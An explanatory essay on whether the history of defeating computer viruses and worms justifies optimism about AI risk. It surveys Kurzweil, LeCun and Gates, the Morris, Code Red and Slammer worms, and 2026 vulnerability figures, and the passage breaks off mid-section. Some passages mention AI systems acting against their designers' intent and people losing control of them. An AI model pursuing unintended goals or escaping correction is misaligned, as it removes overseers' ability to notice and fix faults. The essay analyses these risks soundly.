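# Computer Viruses and Other Solved Technical Problems as Grounds for Optimism about AI Risk

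## What is the argument from computer viruses, and who makes it?

The argument from computer viruses uses a historical comparison to support optimism about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When computer viruses first appeared, some people expected them to ruin the networks they spread through. Programmers and security companies built defences, and the networks survived. People who make the argument expect adequate defences to be built against the dangers of AI too. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil set it out in October 2000, replying to a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy had published that April. Other technologists have since made much the same argument using aircraft, cars or electricity instead of viruses.

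The comparison relies on a few terms from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a software fault that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not want. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change that corrects one known fault. Suppose a mail program mishandles very long messages, so that the sender can run commands on the recipient's computer. The mishandling is the vulnerability, a message written to trigger it is an exploit, and an update that makes the program reject such messages is a patch. Viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves. A *virus* spreads by attaching to other programs, while a *worm* spreads across networks on its own.

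### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had worked on computer networking for much of the 25 years before writing *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The article, published in the magazine Wired, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Joy thought these fields differed from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves. An engineered germ or a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself could multiply beyond anyone's control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Making one would also take little more than knowledge, while a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

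Joy had considered runaway copying on computer networks and set it aside as a lesser problem. It "can be a nuisance", he wrote, and at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network. The newer technologies threatened physical damage, and Joy doubted that defences against them would work. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and that nobody could build adequate shields against any of the three technologies in the time available. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, along with the later treaties on biological and chemical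 arms.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible and dangerous, and pointed out that he had helped alert Joy to the dangers. But he disagreed about the remedy. Kurzweil argued that a ban on whole fields would drive them underground, where the least responsible people would hold the expertise, and would deprive patients of future treatments. He preferred narrow prohibitions, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment, combined with regulatory oversight and defences designed for each technology.

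Near the end of the reply, Kurzweil presented computer viruses as a "test case" that offers "a small measure of comfort". He recalled the early fear that viruses would grow more sophisticated until they destroyed the networks they lived in, but said the technological "immune system" that developed in response had been "largely effective". Viruses still did damage, which he estimated at much less than one-tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and communication links.

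The second step answers the objection that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone. Kurzweil agrees, but claims that this strengthens his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write and release them, and society is fairly relaxed about defending against them. Fewer people would be willing to release a lethal self-replicating entity, and the response to it would be "vastly more intense". If a relaxed defence can contain viruses, a determined one should be able to contain a lethal threat that fewer people would create.

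Kurzweil gives no calculation for the one-tenth of 1 percent in his first step. A ratio of damage to benefit suits many small harms, but it is a poor measure of a danger whose worst case would end the benefits along with everything else. His second step concerns the effort put into stopping a threat, but the outcome also depends on how hard the threat is to stop. To use purely illustrative numbers, a lethal pathogen might draw a hundred times the response that a computer virus does and still be a thousand times harder to stop. Kurzweil also offers no past case in which a deadlier threat drew a stronger response.

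Kurzweil kept using the example. In a discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said the old forecast had been right that viruses would become more sophisticated but wrong that they would shut down the networks, because the defences had kept pace. He now expected the response to lethal man-made pathogens to be "hundreds of times more intense". Four years later, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that viruses caused billions of dollars of damage and put the benefits of electronic communication at hundreds of times the harm, whereas his figure from 2000 had implied a ratio of more than a thousand. He said that defenders answered a clever new virus within hours or days and that nobody had taken the Internet down for even a few seconds, but he added that software pathogens had to stay on the list of concerns.

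In the 2006 version, Kurzweil credits the success partly to the absence of regulation, since programmers could release a new defence without a licence or a certificate. This fits poorly with his recommendation in 2000 of regulatory oversight for physical replicators. If the absence of regulation helped make the defences quick, the same success may not extend to a technology that governments regulate closely because it is dangerous.

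All of these versions are about things that copy themselves. Joy's list included highly intelligent robots, but Kurzweil ranked them last among his concerns, after genetics and nanotechnology. The virus example applies to them only as far as they resemble a virus, and an AI system could be dangerous without copying itself. Anyone applying the argument to AI therefore has to say which features of the virus case matter. Later versions mostly drop replication and rely on the history of engineering.

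### Turbojets and other precedents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known comparison with aviation in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He was responding to the fear, which he attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a superintelligent system with even a slight flaw would escape human control as soon as someone switched it on. LeCun likened this to supposing that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and send it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard. He said nobody would be that stupid, and that airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He added that almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

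In a note inserted into LeCun's answer, TIME's editor pointed out that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. Trial and error means making something safe by letting it fail, studying the failure and correcting it. This doesn't refute LeCun, since airliners did become safe and few people would now give them up. But the method depends on failures, which can be deadly, and on people surviving to learn from them.

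In a statement reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun says he expects AI to become safe by "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did. He grants that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, but says it "will not wipe out humanity". The aviation record cannot support that last claim, because no plane crash could have wiped out humanity.

LeCun also makes a separate argument about design. He told TIME that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, and that future systems could have built-in objectives and guardrails that their outputs would be unable, by construction, to violate. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report on one of his talks, he combined the two arguments, saying that AI systems would be safe by construction and that careful engineering and regulation would bring the risk to a level comparable with air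 travel. The arguments are still different, because guardrails that worked by construction would make a system safe from its first day, without a long series of failures to learn from. The history of the turbojet is evidence for gradual refinement, but it is little evidence either way on whether such guardrails are possible.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* between LeCun and James Manyika of Google, does not repeat the turbojet comparison. Little should be read into the omission, because the conversation is mostly about AI in science and the limits of language models and hardly touches on safety. Transport safety comes up once, with AI as the safety device, when LeCun credits neural networks with the automatic braking systems that, he says, reduced frontal collisions in Europe by 40 percent. On control, he expects AI systems to work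 like a staff of research assistants, and says that even if they are better than people at individual problems, "we will still be their boss". His support for this is an analogy with supervisors and doctoral students.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* makes a broader version of the argument. It lists fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet as technologies that brought rapid innovation and real risks while institutions raced to catch up. Fire burned down whole cities until societies added fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. These measures protected people without making fire itself less dangerous, whereas LeCun's engineers made the engine itself reliable.

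### Gates in 2023 and 2026

Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, put the argument most plainly in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published in July 2023. He observed that AI was not the first innovation to bring new threats and concluded, "We've done it before." The first car crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. Gates also wrote that every software security patch follows many hours of searching for flaws by people with good and bad intentions, and that AI would speed up the search on both sides. He wanted defenders to have the best tools and opposed a temporary halt to AI development because criminals would not observe it. He expected deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI, to lead to a cycle of detection and evasion in which neither side wins outright.

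People who quote the essay's slogan tend to leave out the essay's limited scope. Gates confined it to risks that were already present or soon would be, and set aside AI that can learn any subject or task. He left society to reckon with what would happen if such a system established its own goals. The essay is not quite consistent on this, because its opening lines include the fear that a future AI might want to get rid of people among the concerns that past experience should ease. Kelly's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle* quotes an earlier post in which Gates called that problem possible but no more urgent than it had been before the latest advances.

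On 26 August 2026 Gates published a longer and much darker essay, which also appeared in Italian as *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (2026). It predicts one of the most turbulent periods in human history and complains that the world is not preparing for it. Gates names three large risks:

- Many jobs will disappear for good.
- AI will help criminals, terrorists and governments, and perhaps AI systems themselves, to do more harm.
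- AI companions could stunt children's development and take the place of human relationships.

He thinks the speed of change makes all of this harder to manage. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but does not expect to see one.

Gates writes in *Guest essay*, an abridged English version, that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", which seems to reverse his 2023 position. The line comes from a passage on why people underestimate how much AI will change. The full essay then discusses the personal computer, which took twenty years to change working life significantly, and the move from farm to office work, which took generations and created new jobs for human minds. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) gives the same two reasons, the pace of change and its effect on work. Gates also called the AI era "utterly,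 absolutely, completely, totally different" in a New York Times interview, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), while disputing the claim that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. None of these remarks is about whether engineers can find and correct faults in AI systems.

Other parts of the essay come closer to addressing that question. On cyberattacks, Gates reports that the best security experts he knows are frightened because attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can fix all the vulnerabilities. In a short paragraph on AI systems, he writes that they already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend and that people could lose control of more powerful ones, and he promises to return to the subject. He told GeekWire that he used to think of losing control as a problem for "many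 years from now" but is no longer convinced of that. He has not withdrawn the claim that people managed earlier dangers, however, and he still draws on such precedents. The international body he proposes would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties.

### The argument restated

Applying the argument to AI requires three more terms. A *trained model* is an AI system whose behaviour comes from numbers (its weights) that a training procedure adjusts on data, rather than from rules that programmers write, as in ordinary software. In one common procedure, which LeCun and Manyika describe, people rate a model's outputs, and the system adjusts its weights so that good outputs get higher scores and bad ones lower. An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best by some measure. A chess program does this when one part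 proposes moves and another scores them. Only some trained models are optimisers. LeCun holds that a pure language model does not search, but that a system that generates many answers and selects the best one performs a primitive kind of search. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

With these terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. Past technologies, computer networks among them, created serious dangers that some informed people expected to get out of hand.
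2. People reduced those dangers to a tolerable level by noticing failures and correcting them.
3. Advanced AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made correction possible.
4. Where AI is more dangerous than they were, people will put correspondingly more effort into correcting it.
5. Therefore, people will probably reduce the dangers of advanced AI to a tolerable level too.

No single author asserts all five lines in this form. Kurzweil supplies the history and the fourth premise. LeCun relies on the second and third premises, telling TIME that "we're in the same situation for AI". In 2023, Gates claimed the resemblance only for near-term risks. The conclusion is that harm will probably stay at a tolerable level, so it allows for some harm, and a single counterexample would not refute it.

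Most of the weight rests on the third premise, and the virus case gives an idea of what it involves. Users or security researchers noticed that machines were misbehaving. Programmers could trace the trouble to a particular fault and change the code. Enough owners installed the patch before the damage grew much worse. The losses in the meantime, mainly files, money and working time, left everybody able to carry on. For AI, the argument accordingly needs four conditions:

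- **The failure is noticed.** If a model pursues something other than what its developers intend, they have to find out.
- **It can be fixed.** Developers need a way to change the model so that the fault goes away.
- **The fix is applied in time.** A correction that exists only in a laboratory protects nobody who is using the faulty system.
- **People survive the failures that come first.** Trial and error needs someone to carry out the next trial.

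The last condition affects how strictly the other three must hold. Defenders against computer viruses could miss an infection, write a poor patch or install it late, and still do better the next time, because no failure was final. If a single failure could be final, people would have to notice the fault, fix it and apply the fix before that failure happened.

In his warning, Joy had already challenged the conditions about time and survival. He thought shields would come too late, and that a society which did the right thing only as a last resort might "lose the chance to do it at all". He and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about computer viruses. Joy called runaway copying on networks a nuisance, and Kurzweil said its harm was a tiny fraction of the benefit.

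## How were computer viruses and worms brought under control?

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental virus in November 1983 for a seminar on computer security. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that the work took eight hours. He hid the virus in a new graphics program, which he announced on the system's bulletin board. Whenever someone ran an infected program, the virus ran with that person's permissions and could infect their other programs. In each of five controlled trials, it gained full control of the machine within an hour, and the average time was under thirty minutes. It infected even users who knew that a trial was under way.

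Cohen deliberately avoided exploiting any vulnerability. The virus did only what its users had permission to do, so fixing flaws in the system would not have stopped it. He concluded that viruses can spread through any general-purpose system whose users share programs, and that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which most users would find unacceptable.

### Why no detector can be perfect

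Cohen also proved that no program can tell viruses from other programs without error. Suppose a perfect detector, D, could correctly determine whether any program infects others. An attacker could then write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and first runs it on C's own code. If D classifies C as a virus, C does nothing. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects other programs. D is wrong about C either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Watching how programs behave does not avoid the problem. A legitimate compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions, can produce a new version of itself, and that makes it a virus by Cohen's definition.

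The theorem does not make virus detection hopeless, as Evans (2017) points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. It shows that every detector fails on at least one program, which an attacker can build around that detector, but a detector may still rarely fail on the programs people actually encounter. The proof's contradiction also does not arise if the detector sometimes answers "not sure", and a cautious user can decline to run any program that gets that answer.

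Cohen gave an example of useful but imperfect detection. His sample virus marked each infected file with the first line "1234567" so it would not infect the same file twice. A program that refuses to run files with that first line stops the virus completely. An attacker who learns of the check can change the line to "123456", and the defender then needs a new check. Cohen expected that viruses and defences would coexist in a shifting balance, and that nobody could predict the outcome except in the simplest cases.

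### Signature scanning and IBM's immune system

Anti-virus companies turned the check for one particular virus into an industry. Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, written at IBM in the 1990s, describes the usual procedure:

1. Somebody finds a new virus, and an informal international network of collectors passes samples around.
2. An analyst translates the virus's machine code into readable instructions and works out what it does and how it attaches itself to other programs.
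3. The analyst chooses a *signature*, a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and is unlikely to occur in legitimate software.
4. The company adds the signature to its scanner and the method of attachment to its repair tool, then sends both to customers as an update.
5. The scanner searches files, memory and the start-up areas of disks for every signature on its list. When it finds one, the repair tool can usually restore the infected program.

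An analyst who chose the sixteen bytes badly could make the scanner flag harmless software, because many programs share stretches of code. A match by pure chance would be next to impossible, since sixteen bytes can take about 3 × 10^38 values, but programs are not random. Kephart thought a false alarm could do more harm than a virus, because users might delete good programs or stop using the scanner. At least one software maker sued an anti-virus company over a false alarm.

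Virus scanners could end an outbreak even if many machines lacked them, because an outbreak dies out when each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected machine would infect two others if nobody had a scanner, and that scanners on 60 percent of machines block the virus. Each infected machine then infects 0.8 others on average. An outbreak that begins with 100 machines adds 80, then 64, and dies out after infecting about 500 in total.

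Kephart doubted that the procedure would keep working. Analysts already knew of about 2,000 viruses for the DOS operating system, and two or three more appeared each day. Extending the growth curve gave 10 million viruses by January 2000, although he advised readers to treat that figure very sceptically. Analysing a virus took hours or days, updates went out about once a month, and many customers ran scanners more than a year out of date.

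His team at IBM therefore designed a system to do the analyst's work automatically. Monitoring programs looked for suspicious changes to files and behaviour typical of viruses. If the scanner could not attribute the trouble to a known virus, the system ran and copied a set of decoy programs so that the virus would infect them. Any change to a decoy almost certainly meant a virus was present, and the changed decoy contained a sample of it. The system then compared the infected decoys, picked out sequences of instructions common to all of them, and estimated how likely each was to occur in ordinary software by checking shorter fragments against half a gigabyte of legitimate programs. The sequence with the lowest estimate became the signature. In the last part of the design, an infected computer would send its neighbours a "kill signal" carrying the cure, and infected neighbours would pass it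 on.

In three years in the laboratory, the decoys captured more than 2,000 viruses, and the system extracted signatures for roughly 1,500 of them. IBM needed one expert working half-time, while some competitors employed a dozen or more. But the "immune system" that Kurzweil praised in 2000 had relied on a good deal of human labour. A person still checked the repair information, updates still went out from a central source, and the kill signal existed only in theoretical models.

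### The Morris worm

Scanning did little against a program that could spread across a network in hours. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet. The Internet at that time linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at research institutions. Copies of the worm accumulated on infected machines until many of these machines could do no other work.

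The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines has a weak basis. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the figure reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the losses between $100,000 and $10 million.

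The worm had four ways into a machine. It sent overlong input to fingerd, a program that gives out information about users. It used a debugging command in the mail program sendmail, which let a stranger send commands in place of a recipient's address. It guessed passwords, and it moved between machines whose owners had set them to accept logins from one another without a password.

The fault in fingerd was a *buffer overflow*. A program sets aside a fixed space in memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If the program does not check the length of the data, a long message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored after it, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker can therefore write a message that makes the program run the attacker's own instructions.

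In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) traced the fault to a standard C routine that reads input without any limit on length. Programmers could patch fingerd by replacing its one call to that routine. Spafford also proposed writing bounded versions of all such routines and replacing the old ones in every important system program. This is a *structural fix*, a design change that removes a whole class of faults at once. Both a patch and a structural fix were available for each of the worm's ways in, and Spafford suggested the first three design changes below.

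| Way in | Correcting the particular fault | Changing the design |
|---|---|---|
| Overlong input to fingerd | Replace one call in fingerd | Replace every unbounded call in important system programs |
| Debugging command in sendmail | Switch the command off | Replace sendmail with several simpler programs |
| Guessed passwords | Choose better passwords | Keep the encrypted passwords in a file that only administrators can read |
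| Trust between machines | Turn the feature off at one site | Require a password for every connection |

The immediate response consisted mostly of patches. Staff at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the worm on the first night. The Berkeley group published a preliminary patch for sendmail before dawn and had posted patches for both software faults by Thursday night. GAO reports that most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also kept news of the patches from reaching them.

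Getting everyone to install the patches took much longer. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied their own versions. During those weeks, intruders entered computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a fault in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had sent out patches for in October. Mitre had patched many of its machines but not the one the intruders found, and the supplier of some of Livermore's machines had not released a patch. Attackers also learn where a fault is when a patch is published, so administrators have to install each patch before intruders can exploit the fault.

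In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five core staff and more than a hundred specialists on call. CERT could coordinate and advise, but it had no authority to make anyone install anything.

### The worms of 2001 to 2004

The weakness in patch distribution did much more harm once businesses and households were online. Microsoft released a patch for a buffer overflow in its web server software on 26 June 2001, and the Code Red worm began to exploit the flaw on 12 July. The worm's first version spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and Brown.

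Moore and colleagues then tested 10,000 of those machines, chosen at random, every day. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32 percent were patched when the worm started spreading again on 1 August. The share then rose to 64 percent. Many of the machines appeared to be office or home computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

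Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, left no time for such a response. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had existed since the previous July. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. CAIDA (2003), an Internet measurement group, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all, and its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

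*Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but came too late to prevent infections. Slammer was also unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little other traffic. Blocking a worm that travelled over ordinary web connections could have done more harm than the worm.

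Blaster and Sobig.F followed in August 2003, and MyDoom in January 2004. Blaster spread directly between Windows computers, while Sobig.F and MyDoom arrived as email attachments.

Nobody knows precisely what all this cost. The consultancy Computer Economics estimated that Code Red and its successors cost $2.6 billion, including $1.5 billion in lost productivity (Pinsent Masons, *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide*). A speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives cited estimates of at least $525 million for Blaster and more than $500 million for Sobig.F. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan quotes a figure of $37.1 billion for Sobig from the firm Mi2g, which he says is not necessarily well respected. That is about seventy times the estimate for Sobig.F, a gap that is hard to explain even if Mi2g counted several versions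 of Sobig. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a study for the US Congress by Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004), found estimates of worldwide losses in 2003 ranging from $13 billion for viruses and worms to $226 billion for all overt attacks, and called the underlying method basically anecdotal. Kurzweil may well be right that the damage was a tiny fraction of the benefit, but figures this uncertain cannot show how large the fraction was.

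### What changed after 2002

In January 2002, a year before Slammer, Microsoft launched an initiative to improve the security of its software, as New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* notes. Gates told all staff in a memo to choose security whenever it competed with new features. The company then halted most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched existing code for faults. None of this could repair the copies already in use, and the worms of 2003 attacked software that customers had been running for some time.

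Microsoft therefore also changed how it delivered patches and gradually took over the job of installing them, which Code Red's victims had neglected. From October 2003 it released most patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan their testing. A major update to Windows XP in August 2004 urged users to turn on automatic updates, and by 2015 home users of Windows 10 could hardly refuse them.

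The 2004 update also turned on the Windows firewall by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections that no program on the computer had requested. Blaster had spread by connecting to a faulty Windows service that was listening on almost every PC. The firewall did not fix this or any other vulnerability, but it kept outside computers from reaching the service, which closed off a common route for worms. It did not stop infected attachments, which users downloaded and opened themselves.

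Other measures made buffer overflows harder to exploit. Processors and operating systems stopped running instructions stored in memory meant for data, which blocks attacks that send instructions inside a long message. Address randomisation moves the parts of a program around in memory, so that attackers do not know which address to aim for. Compilers began to add a secret value next to important addresses, along with a check that stops the program if an overflow has changed the value. Some attackers responded by combining fragments of the program's own instructions instead of sending new ones, and others found a second vulnerability that revealed the addresses. A working exploit now took more skill and often several vulnerabilities, but the measures did not remove the underlying faults. In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it patched each year still involved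 unsafe memory handling.

*Memory-safe languages* prevent most such faults. In Java, the running program checks each access to a buffer and stops if the access falls outside it. Rust makes similar checks, and its compiler also rejects code that might use memory after the program has freed it. Programmers can still switch off some of these protections in marked sections of Rust code.

Google's figures for Android give the clearest measure of what memory-safe languages can achieve. Memory-safety faults made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 percent in 2022 and 24 percent in 2024. The yearly number of these faults also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink merely because other faults became more common. Google left most of the old code alone and wrote an increasing share of its new code in memory-safe languages. This helped quickly because new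 code contains a disproportionate share of the vulnerabilities. Google described the link as a correlation, and other security work was under way at the same time, but the fall was largest in the category of faults that these languages are designed to eliminate.

### What patches did and what structural fixes did

Patches stopped particular worms. Code Red and Slammer could not infect a machine that had the right patch, and automatic updates extended that protection to people who would never have installed a patch themselves. But patching the fingerd fault in 1988 did not prevent the web server fault of 2001 or the database fault of 2003, although all three were buffer overflows. Spafford had described the general problem, and a way to reduce it, within weeks of the Morris worm. The industry kept patching individual cases for decades, partly because replacing old code is expensive and partly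 because each patch fixed the immediate problem.

Worms also kept spreading even when patches were already available. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Moore and colleagues had concluded after the Code Red worm that patching alone could not contain worms.

Structural fixes don't depend on anyone finding the individual fault first, but they take longer to arrive and each covers only one class of fault. A memory-safe fingerd would have closed one of the Morris worm's routes, but the worm could still have spread through the debugging command, guessed passwords and trusted machines. Cohen's original virus used no fault, so it would have run just as well in a memory-safe language. Much of the improvement between 2003 and 2020 came instead from measures such as firewalls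 and memory protections, which left the faults in place but made them harder to reach or use.

### Why defenders could recover

Defenders had a great advantage because they could capture a virus or worm and take it apart. During the Morris outbreak, many people feared that the worm was secretly altering files. Spafford studied three independent reconstructions of its code, one of which compiled into a program almost identical to the original, and found no instructions for damaging files or stealing data. Nobody had compared copies from different sites, so he acknowledged that he couldn't rule out an attacker having sent special versions to selected targets, but he thought this highly unlikely. Two analysts at the company eEye also took Code Red apart, working through the night after they received the first records of its attacks.

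Owners could also recover infected machines. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from memory, although an unpatched machine could catch it again within minutes. Virus writers had reason to leave infected programs working, since a user whose program broke would look for the cause, and so repair tools could restore many of these programs. Where repair failed, owners could erase the disk and reinstall clean software. Cohen had noticed that restoring from backups would not remove a virus that waited long enough before doing damage, because the backups would contain it too.

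Defenders deserve only part of the credit for limiting the damage. Slammer had no destructive instructions, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* judged that its effects would probably have been far worse with them. Experts told GAO that small changes to the Morris worm would have let it erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. Some later programs did destroy data. The Witty worm damaged the disks of about 12,000 computers in March 2004, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, cost about $10 billion, according to a White House estimate.

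Even a deliberately destructive worm could do only limited damage, as far as anyone could calculate. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the Slammer study, estimated the damage from the worst plausible worm attack on Windows computers in the United States. Their estimate, which they admitted was crude, came to under half of one percent of a year's national output (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). Cohen had made the underlying point in the 1980s by comparing computer viruses with disease. He thought a disease that spread to everyone without symptoms and then killed all its carriers at the same moment would leave only a few remote villages alive. The equivalent computer virus, he wrote, would probably stop most computer use for a significant period and wreak havoc on governments, banks and businesses.

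## Is software security a solved problem today?

Software security is under control in some respects and getting worse in others. The measures described above have made worms like Slammer much harder to write. But software still contains a great many vulnerabilities, attackers still exploit some of them, and in 2026 AI began to find them faster than many organisations could fix them.

### What the current figures show

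The usual measure is the number of entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each published vulnerability its own ID. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists about 24,600 entries for 2022, 39,700 for 2024 and 47,800 for 2025 in its dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Its monthly figures for January to November 2026 add up to about 106,000. November 2026 had 17,223 entries, almost six times as many as November 2025.

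Forecasters underestimated the number of CVE entries in 2026. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted about 59,400 for the year, with a 90 percent range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). At mid-year it raised its forecast to about 66,000, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), and the count passed that in September. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000, above the top of the February range.

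The catalogue counts the vulnerabilities that people find and publish, so the count also rises when they look harder or report more. In May, Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the excess up to April to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting, and denied that software had suddenly become less secure. Linux developers similarly raised the figures for 2024 and 2025 when they began to issue CVE numbers for thousands of bug fixes. The Stack points out that a high count can be a good sign, because companies with mature security programmes find more of their own faults. But the same article also reports that more than 8,000 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an outsider's code run in the browsers of a website's visitors and which programmers have known how to avoid for decades.

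Severity ratings are not enough to determine whether the new entries matter. Trend Micro reports that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical roughly halved as the total grew, but Epoch AI reports that the share rated high or critical rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 50 percent in the first eleven months of 2026. Ratings also describe how much harm an attack could do, and most vulnerabilities are never attacked.

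The security company VulnCheck knew of real attacks on only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities published by mid-November, or 1.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) cite higher earlier estimates of 2.6 percent for 2019 and about 6 percent from another study. They expect the share to keep falling because the number of exploited vulnerabilities stays fairly steady while the number of published ones grows. A falling percentage is therefore poor evidence that anyone is safer. The count also misses attacks that nobody noticed, and even a small share can matter, since the Slammer worm needed only one vulnerability to spread.

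It is harder to say how quickly attacks begin. In a November 2026 thread that Rajan Menon reposted, the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth put the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days. The figure can be negative because attackers use some vulnerabilities, called *zero-days*, before the software's maker knows about them. But the thread doesn't explain how the mean was calculated, and a mean can mislead. Suppose attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities ten days after publication and a tenth 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although owners had ten days to install a patch in nine of the ten cases.

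Repairs often take far longer than that. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured how long the maintainers of open-source packages took to resolve reported vulnerabilities. The average ranged from 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages, and was rising. Little-used packages that nobody maintains may account for much of this delay. Large organisations do better, but still leave many vulnerabilities unrepaired. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that companies had fully repaired about 54 percent of vulnerabilities in the devices that connect their networks to the internet within the year, with a median time of 32 days. Estonia's information security authority, RIA, reports in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* that some attackers kept their access even after the victim had installed the patch.

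Losses to ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, are as uncertain as the old estimates for worms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Victims who complained to the FBI reported only about $12 million in losses for 2024, which excludes lost business and repair costs. Neither source's figures cover the total damage, and both predate the AI tools of 2026.

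### Does patching use up the supply of faults?

If a program contains only a few vulnerabilities, each patch leaves attackers noticeably less to work with. But if the supply is practically endless, one more patch is "essentially irrelevant to security", as the security analyst Dan Geer put it (quoted by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos). The argument from computer viruses is stronger if vulnerabilities are few, because correcting failures one at a time would eventually make a system safe.

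Rescorla ran the first real test of this question in 2004, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, by looking for signs that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. If it is, discoveries in any one release of a program should slow down. In Rescorla's simplest model, the rate of discovery at time *t* is *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities the release started with and *b* reflects how quickly people find them. If the rate stays flat, the discoveries have barely reduced the supply.

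Rescorla took a US government index of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003 and kept the programs with at least twenty entries and known release dates. He dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest version listed as containing it, which left 1,391 to analyse. He then looked for a slowdown in three ways:

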